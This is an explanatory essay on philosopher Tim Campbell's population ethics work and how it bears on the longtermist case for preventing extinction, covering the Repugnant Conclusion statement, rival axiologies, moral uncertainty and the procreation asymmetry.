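# Tim Campbell on population ethics, longtermism and existential risk, including risk from AI

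## Tim Campbell's work and the longtermist case for preventing extinction

Tim Campbell is a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He works mainly on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with bringing people into existence. Population ethicists ask whether we can benefit people by creating them, and how to compare two possible populations when one is larger and the other happier.

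Their answers matter for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue from the number of people who could live after us. If humanity died out this century, whether from an engineered pandemic or AI systems nobody could control, none of those people would live. How bad that would be depends partly on whether it is good for more people to live, and population ethicists disagree deeply about this.

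### Campbell's career and publications

Campbell defended his doctoral dissertation, *Personal Ontology and Bioethics*, at Rutgers University in October 2015. On his Institute for Futures Studies profile page, *Tim Campbell*, he describes his subject as the evaluation of different possible futures, including questions about population ethics, personal identity and radically new kinds of subjective experience. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists works by other Timothy Campbells, including a chapter on the philosopher Roberto Esposito and a paper on the ethics of counselling.

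Much of his work in Stockholm is part of Climate Ethics and Future Generations, a large research programme funded by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences. He joined as a postdoctoral researcher. The Institute for Futures Studies' *2021 Report and Self-Evaluation of the Program Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021) describes two quite different projects he worked on. With Martin Kolk and Julia Mosquera, he studied what would happen if everyone had children above the replacement rate. Large inequalities would soon follow, because later generations could not keep reproducing at that rate, and the three conclude that this challenges the idea of a universal right to have that many children. He also helped run a survey in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China on attitudes to climate and debt policies, which found that people's willingness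 to sacrifice for future generations depended more on their trust in politics than on their level of concern.

Longtermism appears late in that report, among the questions that came up after the programme had started. Work by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves prompted the question of whether cost-benefit analyses of climate change go wrong by leaving out losses long after 2100. The report does not attach Campbell's name to this question. The programme's fifth volume of papers, published by the Institute for Futures Studies, includes a chapter by Katie Steele on longtermism and neutrality about extra lives. Campbell's chapter in the same volume, written with Emil Andersson and Gustaf Arrhenius, is on future generations and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

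He came closer to longtermist circles through the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a project the Institute for Futures Studies ran from 2023 to 2025 with funding through the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving. The institute's *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* lists him as a member and describes an agenda ranging from managing outer space to social collapse and emulated minds (minds copied into software). Campbell listed both the centre and the institute as his affiliations in *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2025), which is about the ethics of procreation.

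Campbell edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) with Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. It includes essays on the field's paradoxes, the assumptions behind them, and practical matters such as family size and disability. He also co-edited two collections in honour of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who more or less founded population ethics. *Principles and Persons* (2021) is mostly about personal identity and moral theory, and *Ethics and Existence* (2022) is about population ethics.

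### The longtermist argument

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) define longtermism as the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the long-term future go well. Strong longtermism is the further claim that, in many situations, the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of what we do today. They think this holds even if the "long term" begins a hundred years from now.

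Extinction risk is the probability that the human species dies out prematurely. Existential risk is a broader term, which Greaves and Tarsney (2023) use in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* for the risk of premature extinction or another similarly bad, irreversible outcome. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify, although the species would survive it.

Stripped down, the argument for preventing extinction has three premises and a conclusion:

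1. The future could contain very many people.
2. Their well-being counts as much as ours.
3. We can change the probability that they exist.
4. So even a small cut in extinction risk has enormous expected value.

To find the expected value of an option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Now suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives this century, and nobody if it does not. Some project would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, say from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. The expected number of extra lives is then

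1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000.

A million expected lives is an average over possible outcomes, and the project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The argument works only if we should accept such a small chance of success whenever the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and Tarsney explicitly assume this, in line with orthodox decision theory.

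A trillion is a modest figure for this literature. Greaves and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so full survival would mean 10¹⁷ people, and a 0.1 per cent chance of that gives an expected 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. They leave out space settlement, which would make the number much larger. Greaves and Tarsney start from 10¹⁶ expected future lives and put only about 10⁸ of them in the next hundred years. The 10⁸ figure looks low, since Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births this century, but correcting it only raises the next century's share of the total from 0.000001 per cent to 0.0001 per cent.

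To support the second premise, Greaves and colleagues ask us to choose between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. Most of us would save the two. Economists discount future money because people who expect to be richer later will get less out of an extra pound, but pain does not become milder because it happens later.

One objection to the third premise is that nobody can foresee what an action will do in a thousand years. Greaves and colleagues grant this for most actions. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green. Its position from one moment to the next is unpredictable, but once it drops into the hole it stays there. Extinction is likewise permanent, so anyone who makes it less likely changes the distant future in a predictable way, without needing to forecast anything else about it.

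They then estimate the cost of saving lives by reducing these risks. The researcher Jason Matheny estimated in 2007 that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that would save 50 million expected lives at $400 each. For AI, they suppose that £1 billion in grants lowers the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless by 0.001 per cent. A donation of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas the best short-term charities save about four for the same money. The 0.001 per cent is an assumption, however, and nobody has measured it. The calculation shows how small an effect would be enough, given the other premises, but not whether any grant has that effect.

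Greaves and Tarsney think the argument supports what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to the dangers from technologies such as nuclear weapons, AI and engineered pathogens. The argument does not establish that preventing extinction should displace all other priorities. The best opportunities might run out once the world spent, for example, 2 per cent of its GDP on them. Further money could then do more good if spent on people alive today.

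### Where Campbell's writings bear on it

In his papers on population ethics, Campbell examines whether a moral theory has acceptable implications, or whether a colleague's explanation of some intuition succeeds. He does not write them as defences or critiques of longtermism. He comes closest to stating the longtermist case in *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit*, an Institute for Futures Studies article announcing *Ethics and Existence*. There he says that thinking about how populations compare naturally leads people to place nearly all of the world's potential value in the future, because most of the sentient beings who will ever live probably have not been born yet.

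He illustrates the idea with Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion. The second kills only 80 million more, but it also prevents the births of everyone who would have descended from the first war's survivors. Campbell calls Parfit's commentary "illuminating", but this does not amount to endorsing a ranking of global priorities. The same article, in the institute's words rather than Campbell's, mentions "dangerous artificial intelligence" among the threats that have received more attention as a result.

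Parfit's verdict depends on a premise that the numbered argument leaves unstated, which is that more good lives make the world better. Longtermists need this premise as well as the first three to reach the conclusion, because premise 2 is only about how much people's well-being counts if they exist. Someone could agree that torture in the year 3000 is as bad as torture today and still think that nothing is lost if there are no people in the year 3000.

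Whether that is true depends on the correct population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. The simplest is the total view, on which the outcome with the larger sum of well-being is better, so a trillion extra good lives would be an immense gain. Other axiologies have different implications, and in 2021 Campbell signed a joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion, the best-known objection to the total view. In the Institute for Futures Studies' interview *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, Finneron-Burns describes a contrasting view. If never existing harms nobody, and human lives have no impersonal value (value that is not value for anyone), then one might accept that letting humanity die out is permissible. Arrhenius, who also took part in the interview, called that "a rather controversial view", and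 she agreed.

Campbell has written with Bykvist about one obstacle to the missing premise. Many people believe that creating an ecstatically happy person makes the world better. The easy explanation, that existing is better for her than not existing, has the odd consequence that not existing would be worse for her, even though she would not be there to be worse off. The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson accepts this consequence and says that people who never exist are merely possible persons, for whom things can still be better or worse. In "Persson's Merely Possible Persons" (2020), Bykvist and Campbell defend the view that one can benefit a person without making her better off than she would otherwise have been. If they are right, preventing extinction could benefit the future people it allows to exist. This is an inference from their paper, and it needs the further premise that benefits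 of this kind make an outcome better.

Campbell's chapter *Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics* (2021) bears on the same difficulty. It examines Parfit's suggestion that, if a person's existence consists only of certain physical and mental events and the relations between them, ethics should focus less on persons and more on experiences. This is again an inference, but if Parfit's suggestion is correct, it would matter less that nobody is there to miss a future that never happens, because the experiences would count regardless of whose they are.

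Greaves and colleagues admit that the case against extinction "hangs on our moral view". They offer a different example to people who care about making lives good but not about making more good lives. Advanced AI systems could make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and might do so indefinitely because their code can be copied. Future people would live under those decisions whether or not it is good that there are many people, so we have reason to give the systems the right values. This is a strong reply in defence of longtermism in general, but it doesn't support the claim that preventing extinction in particular should come first.

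Campbell's work also bears on a second premise, that the absence of future happy people gives us moral reasons. Even if a larger happy population would be better, it does not follow that anyone ought to bring it about. Greaves and Tarsney argue only about the value of actions, not about what is permissible. Greaves and colleagues go further, adding the principle that an agent must choose an action if its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and it requires comparatively little extra sacrifice. On this principle, you may refuse to wade into a pond to retrieve a child's football but not to save a drowning child, and they think preventing extinction is like saving the child. The comparison is disputable, because the drowning child already exists. Most people believe that a couple who could have a happy child but choose not to do nothing wrong. In papers with Kaczmarek and with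 Bykvist, Campbell tests philosophers' attempts to explain why.

The remaining premise concerns timing. Greaves and Tarsney's version of the argument begins with the claim that technology has raised existential risk to worrying levels, and that for the first time in history we are creating the means to destroy humanity's whole future. A donor who doubted that the present was special in this way might do better to save the money. Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund that would wait for a good moment to pay out, such as the period before advanced AI is widely deployed. Its trustees would need a way to recognise an exceptional period. *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025), which Campbell co-wrote with five others, examines whether the usual definitions of such a period provide one.

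## The joint statement on the Repugnant Conclusion and the value of survival on rival theories

The longtermist case for preventing extinction is strongest on the total view, because on that view every extra good life adds its full value, however many others there are. People usually reject the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some huge population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives.

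Suppose ten billion people each have a well-being of 100, on a scale where a life below 0 is not worth living. Their total well-being is 1 trillion. Two trillion people who each have a well-being of 1 have a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks their world as better, even though their lives are barely worth living. Most people find this very hard to accept, and population ethicists have spent decades looking for a theory of value that avoids it.

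The conclusion is hard to reject because it follows from steps that look harmless. The first step raises the ten billion people at 100 to 101 and adds two trillion people at 1. This looks like an improvement, since the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second step puts everyone at 2. This also looks like an improvement, since the same people exist, total welfare rises from about 3 trillion to about 4 trillion, and all the inequality disappears. If each world is better than the one before, then the last world, where 2.01 trillion people have lives barely worth living, must be better than the first.

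In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), Huemer calls an argument of this kind the Benign Addition Proof. He thinks every theory designed to escape the Repugnant Conclusion has consequences that are even harder to believe, so we should instead give up the intuition against the conclusion. Average and critical-level views escape it by rejecting the first step. On the average view, adding the two trillion people makes the world far worse, although they are all glad to exist and nobody is harmed. Budolfson and Spears point out in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022) that formal proofs show every escape has some implausible consequence of this kind.

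### What the signatories agreed on

In April 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published a short statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Campbell. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agree on three claims:

1. An approach to population ethics is not inadequate merely because it entails the Repugnant Conclusion.
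2. The fact that many plausible principles lead to the Repugnant Conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.
3. Other properties of an axiology matter too, and may prove decisive.

They add that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in the field.

The signatories explicitly do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the total view. They also leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. Someone could sign and still think that implying the conclusion is strong evidence against the total view, as long as they accept that other evidence could outweigh it. The signatories include Torbjörn Tännsjö, who argues that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and John Broome, who has defended a critical-level view, so Campbell's signature does not show that he supports the total view.

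The statement summarises five arguments for its claims. Each signatory accepts at least one and some reject others, but they don't say who accepts which. The differences matter a good deal for longtermists.

One argument is that our intuitions about the case are unreliable. Nobody can picture a trillion people, and we are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. We may also imagine ourselves in each population and prefer the happier one out of self-interest, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life. Parfit (2016) replied that even if we cannot imagine numbers that large, we understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better. This seems right, but it doesn't help if we are mistaking those lives for bad ones.

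Another argument is that the proofs are reasons to accept the conclusion, and that rival views have similar implications. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average well-being of 0. Adding a billion people at 100 would raise the average to about 1, while adding a trillion people at 2 would raise it to about 1.8. So even on the average view, adding a vast number of barely worthwhile lives can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. Both arguments make the total view more credible.

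The other three are less useful to longtermists. Some signatories think the Repugnant Conclusion may never matter in practice because real populations cannot grow without limit. This is less reassuring for longtermists than in debates about family policy, because Greaves and Tarsney's figure of 10¹⁶ expected future lives is about a million times the number of people alive today. Others doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough for the Repugnant Conclusion to mean anything. If they are right, this also undermines the total view, since without a zero point nobody can tell whether an extra life adds to the total or subtracts from it. The signatories do not draw this inference. The last argument appeals to person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The huge population may then be no worse than the small one if it consists of different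 people who could not have had better lives. But someone who thinks this way may also see little loss in future people never existing.

Spears (2021), the statement's corresponding author, announced it on a forum for effective altruists, where several commenters objected to the format. One agreed with every claim but compared the paper to a petition, and another saw "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority" in a paper with few new arguments. A further complaint was that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent researchers might disagree. Spears replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that collaborative statements are common in other disciplines.

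The complaint about sampling is fair. The signatories chose to sign, and they include Greaves, MacAskill and Tarsney, who have all argued for longtermism. Their agreement shows that serious researchers hold the position, but not that most do. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* puts more emphasis on the Repugnant Conclusion than the statement does. It treats the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, so one cannot escape it just by caring about other values as well. This is compatible with the statement, because a theory can have a problem and still be the best one available. The statement helps longtermists by undercutting a quick way of dismissing the total view, but they still need a positive case for that view.

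### How much survival adds

To see how much the value of survival depends on the total view, suppose ten billion people at a well-being of 50 exist whatever happens, and a trillion more will live at 40 if humanity survives. These are good lives, far better than the lives of muzak and potatoes that Parfit imagined for the Repugnant Conclusion. The axiologies still disagree about whether survival is an improvement, as the table shows. It also shows what happens if the additional people are happier, and if there are twice as many of them.

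| Axiology | 1 trillion extra people at 40 | 1 trillion extra people at 60 | 2 trillion extra people at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Gain of 40 trillion | Gain of 60 trillion | Gain of 120 trillion |
| Average view | Average falls from 50 to 40.1 | Average rises from 50 to 59.9 | Average rises from 50 to 59.95 |
| Critical level of 10 | Gain of 30 trillion | Gain of 50 trillion | Gain of 100 trillion |
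| Critical level of 45 | Loss of 5 trillion | Gain of 15 trillion | Gain of 30 trillion |

On a critical-level view, each additional person adds their well-being minus the critical level to the total. If the critical level is 45, each additional person with a well-being of 40 makes the world worse by 5 points, and the more such people there are, the greater the loss. The huge number of future people in the longtermist argument can therefore count in favour of extinction.

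On the average view, survival is good if the people who come later are happier than everyone else, but the second trillion of them adds only about 0.05 to average welfare. Someone who holds this view could still want to prevent extinction, but she couldn't use the size of the future to argue that doing so matters enormously.

The average should include people who have already died. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, note that living standards have risen over the centuries, so even if they stopped rising now, further generations would raise the all-time average. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a survey of how different theories bear on extinction, points out that most creatures with morally important interests have been wild animals, and that their lives may have been bad on average.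 If so, the average view has the strange implication that adding a trillion miserable people with welfare of −10 to ten billion creatures with welfare of −50 would be a great improvement, because it would raise the average to about −10.4.

Animals matter on the total view as well. Wild land vertebrates declined in number by 28 per cent on average over about forty years, and in 2007 American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens. If wild animals' lives are worth living, human survival might replace a vast number of slightly good lives with a smaller number of very good ones. On the total view that could be a change for the worse, for the same reason that the view implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If wild animals' lives are bad, their decline counts in favour of human survival, but the suffering of farmed animals still counts against it. Mogensen does not try to work out the balance.

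He also describes a version of the total view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as art and understanding and one for simpler pleasures. You total each score separately across a population, and the second total matters only when populations tie on the first. A population with any higher goods is better than any number of people who have only muzak and potatoes. On this version, the best human lives could also outweigh any number of chickens' lives, if those lives are only slightly bad and contain neither higher goods nor their negative counterpart.

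A positive critical level is the more familiar way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but most animals' lives probably fall below any level high enough to do so, and the same could be true of digital minds. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy run by emulated people, in which copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. Such a future might be wonderful on the total view, but if each short-lived copy falls below the critical level, then on the critical-level view every copy makes the future worse and the result is a moral catastrophe.

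Other theories in Mogensen's survey put less weight on adding up well-being. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Suppose one population has two people, with well-being of 10 and 20, and another has a thousand people, one at 10 and the rest at 20. Inequality measured by adding up the gaps between every pair is 10 in the first population and 9,990 in the second. The Gini coefficient, which divides that sum by average well-being and the square of the population size, is about 0.17 in the first and 0.0005 in the second. Egalitarians who add up the gaps therefore have a reason to want fewer people, although they can also care about other things.

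Perfectionists value excellence in areas such as science and art. If they care about the average level of achievement, they might prefer a short, brilliant history to a long and comfortable one. Conservatives in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's sense want to preserve valuable things rather than replace them with better ones. They can value humanity's survival without wanting as many people as possible, which probably comes closer to what most of us care about than the total view does. Mogensen thinks this case for survival is weaker than it looks, partly because humans are destroying many other species that a conservative would want to preserve.

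### Choosing without knowing which axiology is true

Greaves and Ord argue that the total view can dominate our decisions even if we think it is probably false. They treat uncertainty about axiology like uncertainty about ordinary facts, and calculate expected value using our credence (degree of confidence) in each axiology in place of the probability of each outcome. They think this is better than following the theory we find most likely. If we have only 10 per cent credence in that theory, following it could mean choosing an option that we are 90 per cent sure is much worse.

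Someone with 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view needs an exchange rate between the two to evaluate the trillion extra people at 40. She could base it on a change that both views count as good. Raising the ten billion existing people by one point adds 10 billion to the total and 1 to the average, so she could treat one point of average well-being as equivalent to 10 billion points of total well-being. Survival lowers the average by 9.9 points, which is a loss of 99 billion at this rate, and raises the total by 40 trillion. Weighted by her credences, these become an expected loss of 98 billion and an expected gain of 400 billion. So she should favour survival, even though she is 99 per cent sure that it makes the world worse.

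Changing the exchange rate only changes how many people it takes to get this result. Adding newcomers at 40 can never lower the average by more than 10 points, while the total grows with each person added.

In their own calculation, Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view on which the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. They assume that humanity will last another million years with seven billion people per century, or 70 trillion people in all. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives and saves an expected 700 million, so the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. The sacrifice is then worth making as long as your credence in the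 total view is more than about 1 per cent of your credence in the person-affecting view.

This argument makes the 2021 statement more important than it might seem. If the Repugnant Conclusion were enough to refute the total view, your credence in that view should be zero, and it would carry no weight in the calculation. Greaves and Ord think your credence should probably be at least 1 per cent, however much you dislike the Repugnant Conclusion.

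They add that splitting your credence between several critical levels has the same effect as putting it all on their weighted average. If you divide it equally between the total view, whose critical level is 0, and a level of 45, you should act as if the level were 22.5, and the trillion people at 40 are a gain. With 10 per cent on the total view and 90 per cent on the level of 45, the effective level is 40.5, and the same trillion people are a loss. So the argument supports survival only if future lives will be good enough. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose they will be. Mogensen is more worried that most lives, including those of animals, could fall well below a plausible positive critical level.

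The exchange rate is also open to dispute. Some philosophers think such comparisons between moral theories are impossible, in which case the method cannot work. Others want to rescale the theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. As Mogensen explains, if you do this using only the options in front of you, then in a choice between two options the stakes are equal on every theory, so the size of the future no longer gives the total view more influence. The person in the example with 99 per cent credence in the average view would then have to conclude that extinction is better. Greaves and Ord accept that the practical result is uncertain on approaches of this kind, so their conclusion depends heavily on how we compare theories.

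A more general worry is that the method lets tiny credences in extreme theories determine our decisions. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use his secret powers to give you an astronomically large reward. If you always maximise expected value, he can get your wallet by making the promise big enough. They reply that insuring your house also means acting on a small probability, and that a 1 per cent credence in the total view is more like the chance of a fire than the chance that the mugger has magical powers.

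The reply is reasonable for extinction, but they admit that it works less well elsewhere. Their method implies that, for any excellent world, we should prefer some huge population of people whose welfare is barely above the effective critical level, as long as we have some credence in the total and critical-level views, however low. They accept that someone could reasonably reject the method for this reason, though they would rather modify it for extreme cases.

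They also leave out axiologies on which one outcome can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. Mogensen thinks a view of this type is the most plausible way to hold that adding happy people is neutral. The calculation therefore leaves out one of the main reasons people doubt that extinction would deprive the world of anything.

### Parfit's step from persons to experiences

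Campbell's chapter *Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics* discusses another possible route to the total view, Parfit's move from reductionism to an ethics focused on experiences. Reductionism is the view that a person's existence consists only of certain events and the relations between them. In his abstract on PhilPeople, Campbell calls the facts about these events impersonal because they do not presuppose that any person exists.

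Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit was mistaken to move from his view of personal identity to impersonal consequentialism, on which the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. Parfit had also made the related claim that we could describe reality completely without saying that people exist, but he admits in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that this was a mistake. Reductionism does not depend on that claim, since people could exist and still consist only of such events.

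One might resist impersonal ethics by claiming that outcomes can be better or worse only for particular people. Parfit thought this view had its own repugnant conclusion, that a world full of suffering would be no worse than one of excellent lives, at least if different people lived in each.

If Parfit's step from persons to experiences succeeds, it helps the total view against some rivals more than others. This is an inference, not a claim Campbell makes. Suppose the same happy experiences could make up either one long life with a well-being of 80 or two shorter lives at 40 each. On the total view, both come to 80. With a critical level of 10, the long life is worth 70 and the two shorter lives are worth 60 together. It is hard to see why dividing the experiences between two lives should make them worth less if ethics is about experiences and not about whose they are.

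The average view is harder to argue against. Its defenders could average over experiences instead of people, perhaps weighting each experience by how long it lasts. Adding a second trillion happy people would still hardly change the average.

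## Campbell's papers on the procreation asymmetry and what they mean for extinction

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who is bound to be miserable, but that a couple who could have a happy child may decide not to. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Campbell and Kaczmarek state it as the claim that, other things being equal, creating a miserable person is wrong but failing to create a happy person is permissible.

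Some philosophers defend a stronger version. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, argues that we have no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be good, and that adding her does not make the world better. We often seem to reason this way. The people saved by safer roads will have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being will probably be much greater than that of the people saved. Frick quotes John Broome's observation that we routinely ignore these descendants when we judge the value of road safety. Broome has argued against the asymmetry for many years but still finds it intuitive.

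In longtermists' calculations, nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction comes from happy people who would otherwise never exist. On the stronger version of the asymmetry, their happiness is no reason to want humanity to survive, but the misery of other future people is a reason against it. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and one in a thousand of them will be miserable. The 999 billion happy lives seem to count for nothing, and the billion miserable ones make the world worse. So extinction looks better, as the philosopher Nils Holtug has argued.

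The version in Campbell and Kaczmarek's paper is less damaging, because it is only about what is permissible. Letting humanity die out might be permissible and still be a terrible loss.

### Does the asymmetry make extinction better?

Mogensen thinks Holtug's argument fails even against the stronger version, because the argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing together must be bad. He thinks people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this.

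To see why, suppose one person exists with a well-being of 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If "neutral" meant that adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as before, both additions would be as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other. But it is clearly better for the second person to be at 6. So "neutral" has to mean that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor equally good.

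Now compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

A is not better than B, because B only adds two people with lives worth living. C is plausibly better than B, because both contain the same people and the third person gains more than the second loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a miserable person. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

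Mogensen makes a similar reply to David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people. Benatar thinks the pain in a life counts against starting it, but the pleasure doesn't count in favour. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Mogensen replies that a life with great pleasure and a little pain seems better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

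Unfortunately for longtermists, this neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose we could raise the first person's well-being from 5 to 6 while adding a second person at 1. It would be better for both to be at 5, since their well-being would be equal and the total would be higher. But on the asymmetry, having two people at 5 is not better than having only the first person at 5. So raising her to 6 and adding someone at 1 is not better either, although she gains and the new person has a life worth living. In the same way, adding future people could cancel out other benefits of humanity's survival. Mogensen's reply therefore blocks an argument that extinction would be better, but it also makes it harder to show that extinction would be worse.

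A related worry is that the asymmetry makes it wrong to have children at all, because any child might turn out to be miserable and the likelihood of a happy child is supposedly no reason to take the risk. Frick imagines that one in every 1,000 sperm would lead to a miserable child and the rest to happy ones. The parents of the miserable child couldn't tell her that she'd had a good chance of being happy, because any happy child would have been someone else. Frick replies that banning procreation would certainly place a heavy burden on people who want children, whereas any particular miserable child is extremely unlikely to exist. He concludes that people may have children. This permits them to continue the species but doesn't require them to.

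### The Parent Trap

Many philosophers find the asymmetry obvious but struggle to explain it. The demands of pregnancy and childcare don't seem to fully explain why it is permissible to remain childless. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer imagines that we could create a happy person just by pressing a button. It still seems permissible not to press it.

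Campbell and Kaczmarek examine choice-dependent theories, a family of explanations of the asymmetry in which an act's permissibility depends on whether the agent performs it. The main example is moral actualism, which permits an act only if no alternative would be better for actual people. If you don't create a happy person, she is never actual, so nobody has a complaint. If you create a miserable person, he is actual and would have been better off not existing, so you have acted wrongly.

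One problem is that if you decide against creating the miserable person, moral actualism implies that creating him would have been permissible, since he is not actual. Another is that if you must create either Adam with welfare −5 or Eve with welfare −100, moral actualism implies that whichever you choose, your choice is wrong and the other option is permissible. You know this in advance, but you can't take the permissible option, because taking it would make it wrong.

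Philosophers have developed several variants to avoid these problems. On Caspar Hare's version, which Campbell and Kaczmarek call conditional maximisation, you judge each option by considering the people who would exist if you took it. Creating a miserable person is then wrong whatever you actually do, but if your only options are to create Adam or to create Eve, both are wrong.

Spencer's version, stable actualism, combines the two tests. An option passes if it is best for actual people and also best for the people who would exist if you chose it. If any options pass, only those are permissible. Spencer offers two ways to complete the theory for cases where none passes. Hardline actualism forbids every option, while hierarchical actualism permits only those with the least regret. An option's regret is the extra well-being that the people who would exist if you chose it could have had if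 you had chosen differently.

Campbell and Kaczmarek test all four theories with a case they call Wilma's Conundrum. Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, though having a child would meet her emotional needs. She could first take a cure, which would give her child, Pebbles, a happy life but leave Wilma much worse off.

| Wilma's option | Wilma | Pebbles | Regret |
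|---|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | Does not exist | 2 |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 | 1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 | 0 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only person who counts, and she could have been at 12, so the regret is 2. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both of them count. Their total is 11, and the cure would have made it 12, so the regret is 1. If she takes the cure, no other option would have given the two of them a higher total, so the regret is 0.

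Moral actualism and conditional maximisation therefore forbid Wilma to remain childless, because she would have been better off with a miserable child. They also forbid her to have the miserable child. Hierarchical actualism requires her to take the cure, since that option has the least regret. On hardline actualism, if she remains childless, every option is wrong because none passes both tests. If she has Pebbles, with or without the cure, only taking the cure is permissible. On all four theories, she can avoid wrongdoing only by creating a happy child at great cost to herself.

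This is the Parent Trap, in which an option that Wilma is forbidden to take makes it wrong for her to remain childless. It arises whenever parents would be better off having a child and treating her badly than having none, and the child would gain more from being treated well than the parents would lose by treating her well. Campbell and Kaczmarek give the example of a couple in a poor country who would like to raise a child, but whose child would do much better with relatives in a rich one. If the child would gain more from being sent away than the couple would lose, they must have her and send her away rather than remain childless.

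The theories would also require a stranger to create Pebbles at Wilma's expense if his decision had the same effects on Wilma and Pebbles and none on himself. This seems just as strange, so the objection doesn't seem to depend on whether Wilma may give extra weight to her own interests.

Campbell and Kaczmarek then try to repair stable actualism. Their first attempt permits every option when none passes both tests, so Wilma may remain childless. Their second uses the idea of defeat. One option defeats another if it is best for the people who would exist if the agent took the other. When no option passes both tests, an option is permissible only if the option that defeats it is itself defeated. Having Pebbles without the cure defeats childlessness, but is itself defeated by taking the cure, which nothing defeats. So if Wilma remains childless, she acts permissibly, but having a miserable child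 would have been wrong.

Both repairs fail in a simpler case. If Wilma remains childless, her welfare is 10. If she has a child, her welfare is 11 and the child's is −1,000. Remaining childless is not best for Wilma alone, and having the child is not best for the two of them together. So if she has the child, neither option passes both tests, and each defeats the other. Both repaired theories then imply that she acted permissibly, although she created someone with a hellish life for a tiny benefit to herself.

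These results do not refute the asymmetry. Campbell and Kaczmarek allow that someone may still find a choice-dependent theory that works, and note that other kinds of theory handle Wilma's case well. On one of these, agents should minimise total harm, where each person's harm is how much better off she could have been. Childlessness harms Wilma by 2, taking the cure harms her by 10, and having Pebbles without the cure harms Pebbles by 11, so Wilma should remain childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek don't endorse this theory or any of its rivals. They think that if every adequate account of the asymmetry turns out to face devastating objections, we must either live with those objections or give up the asymmetry.

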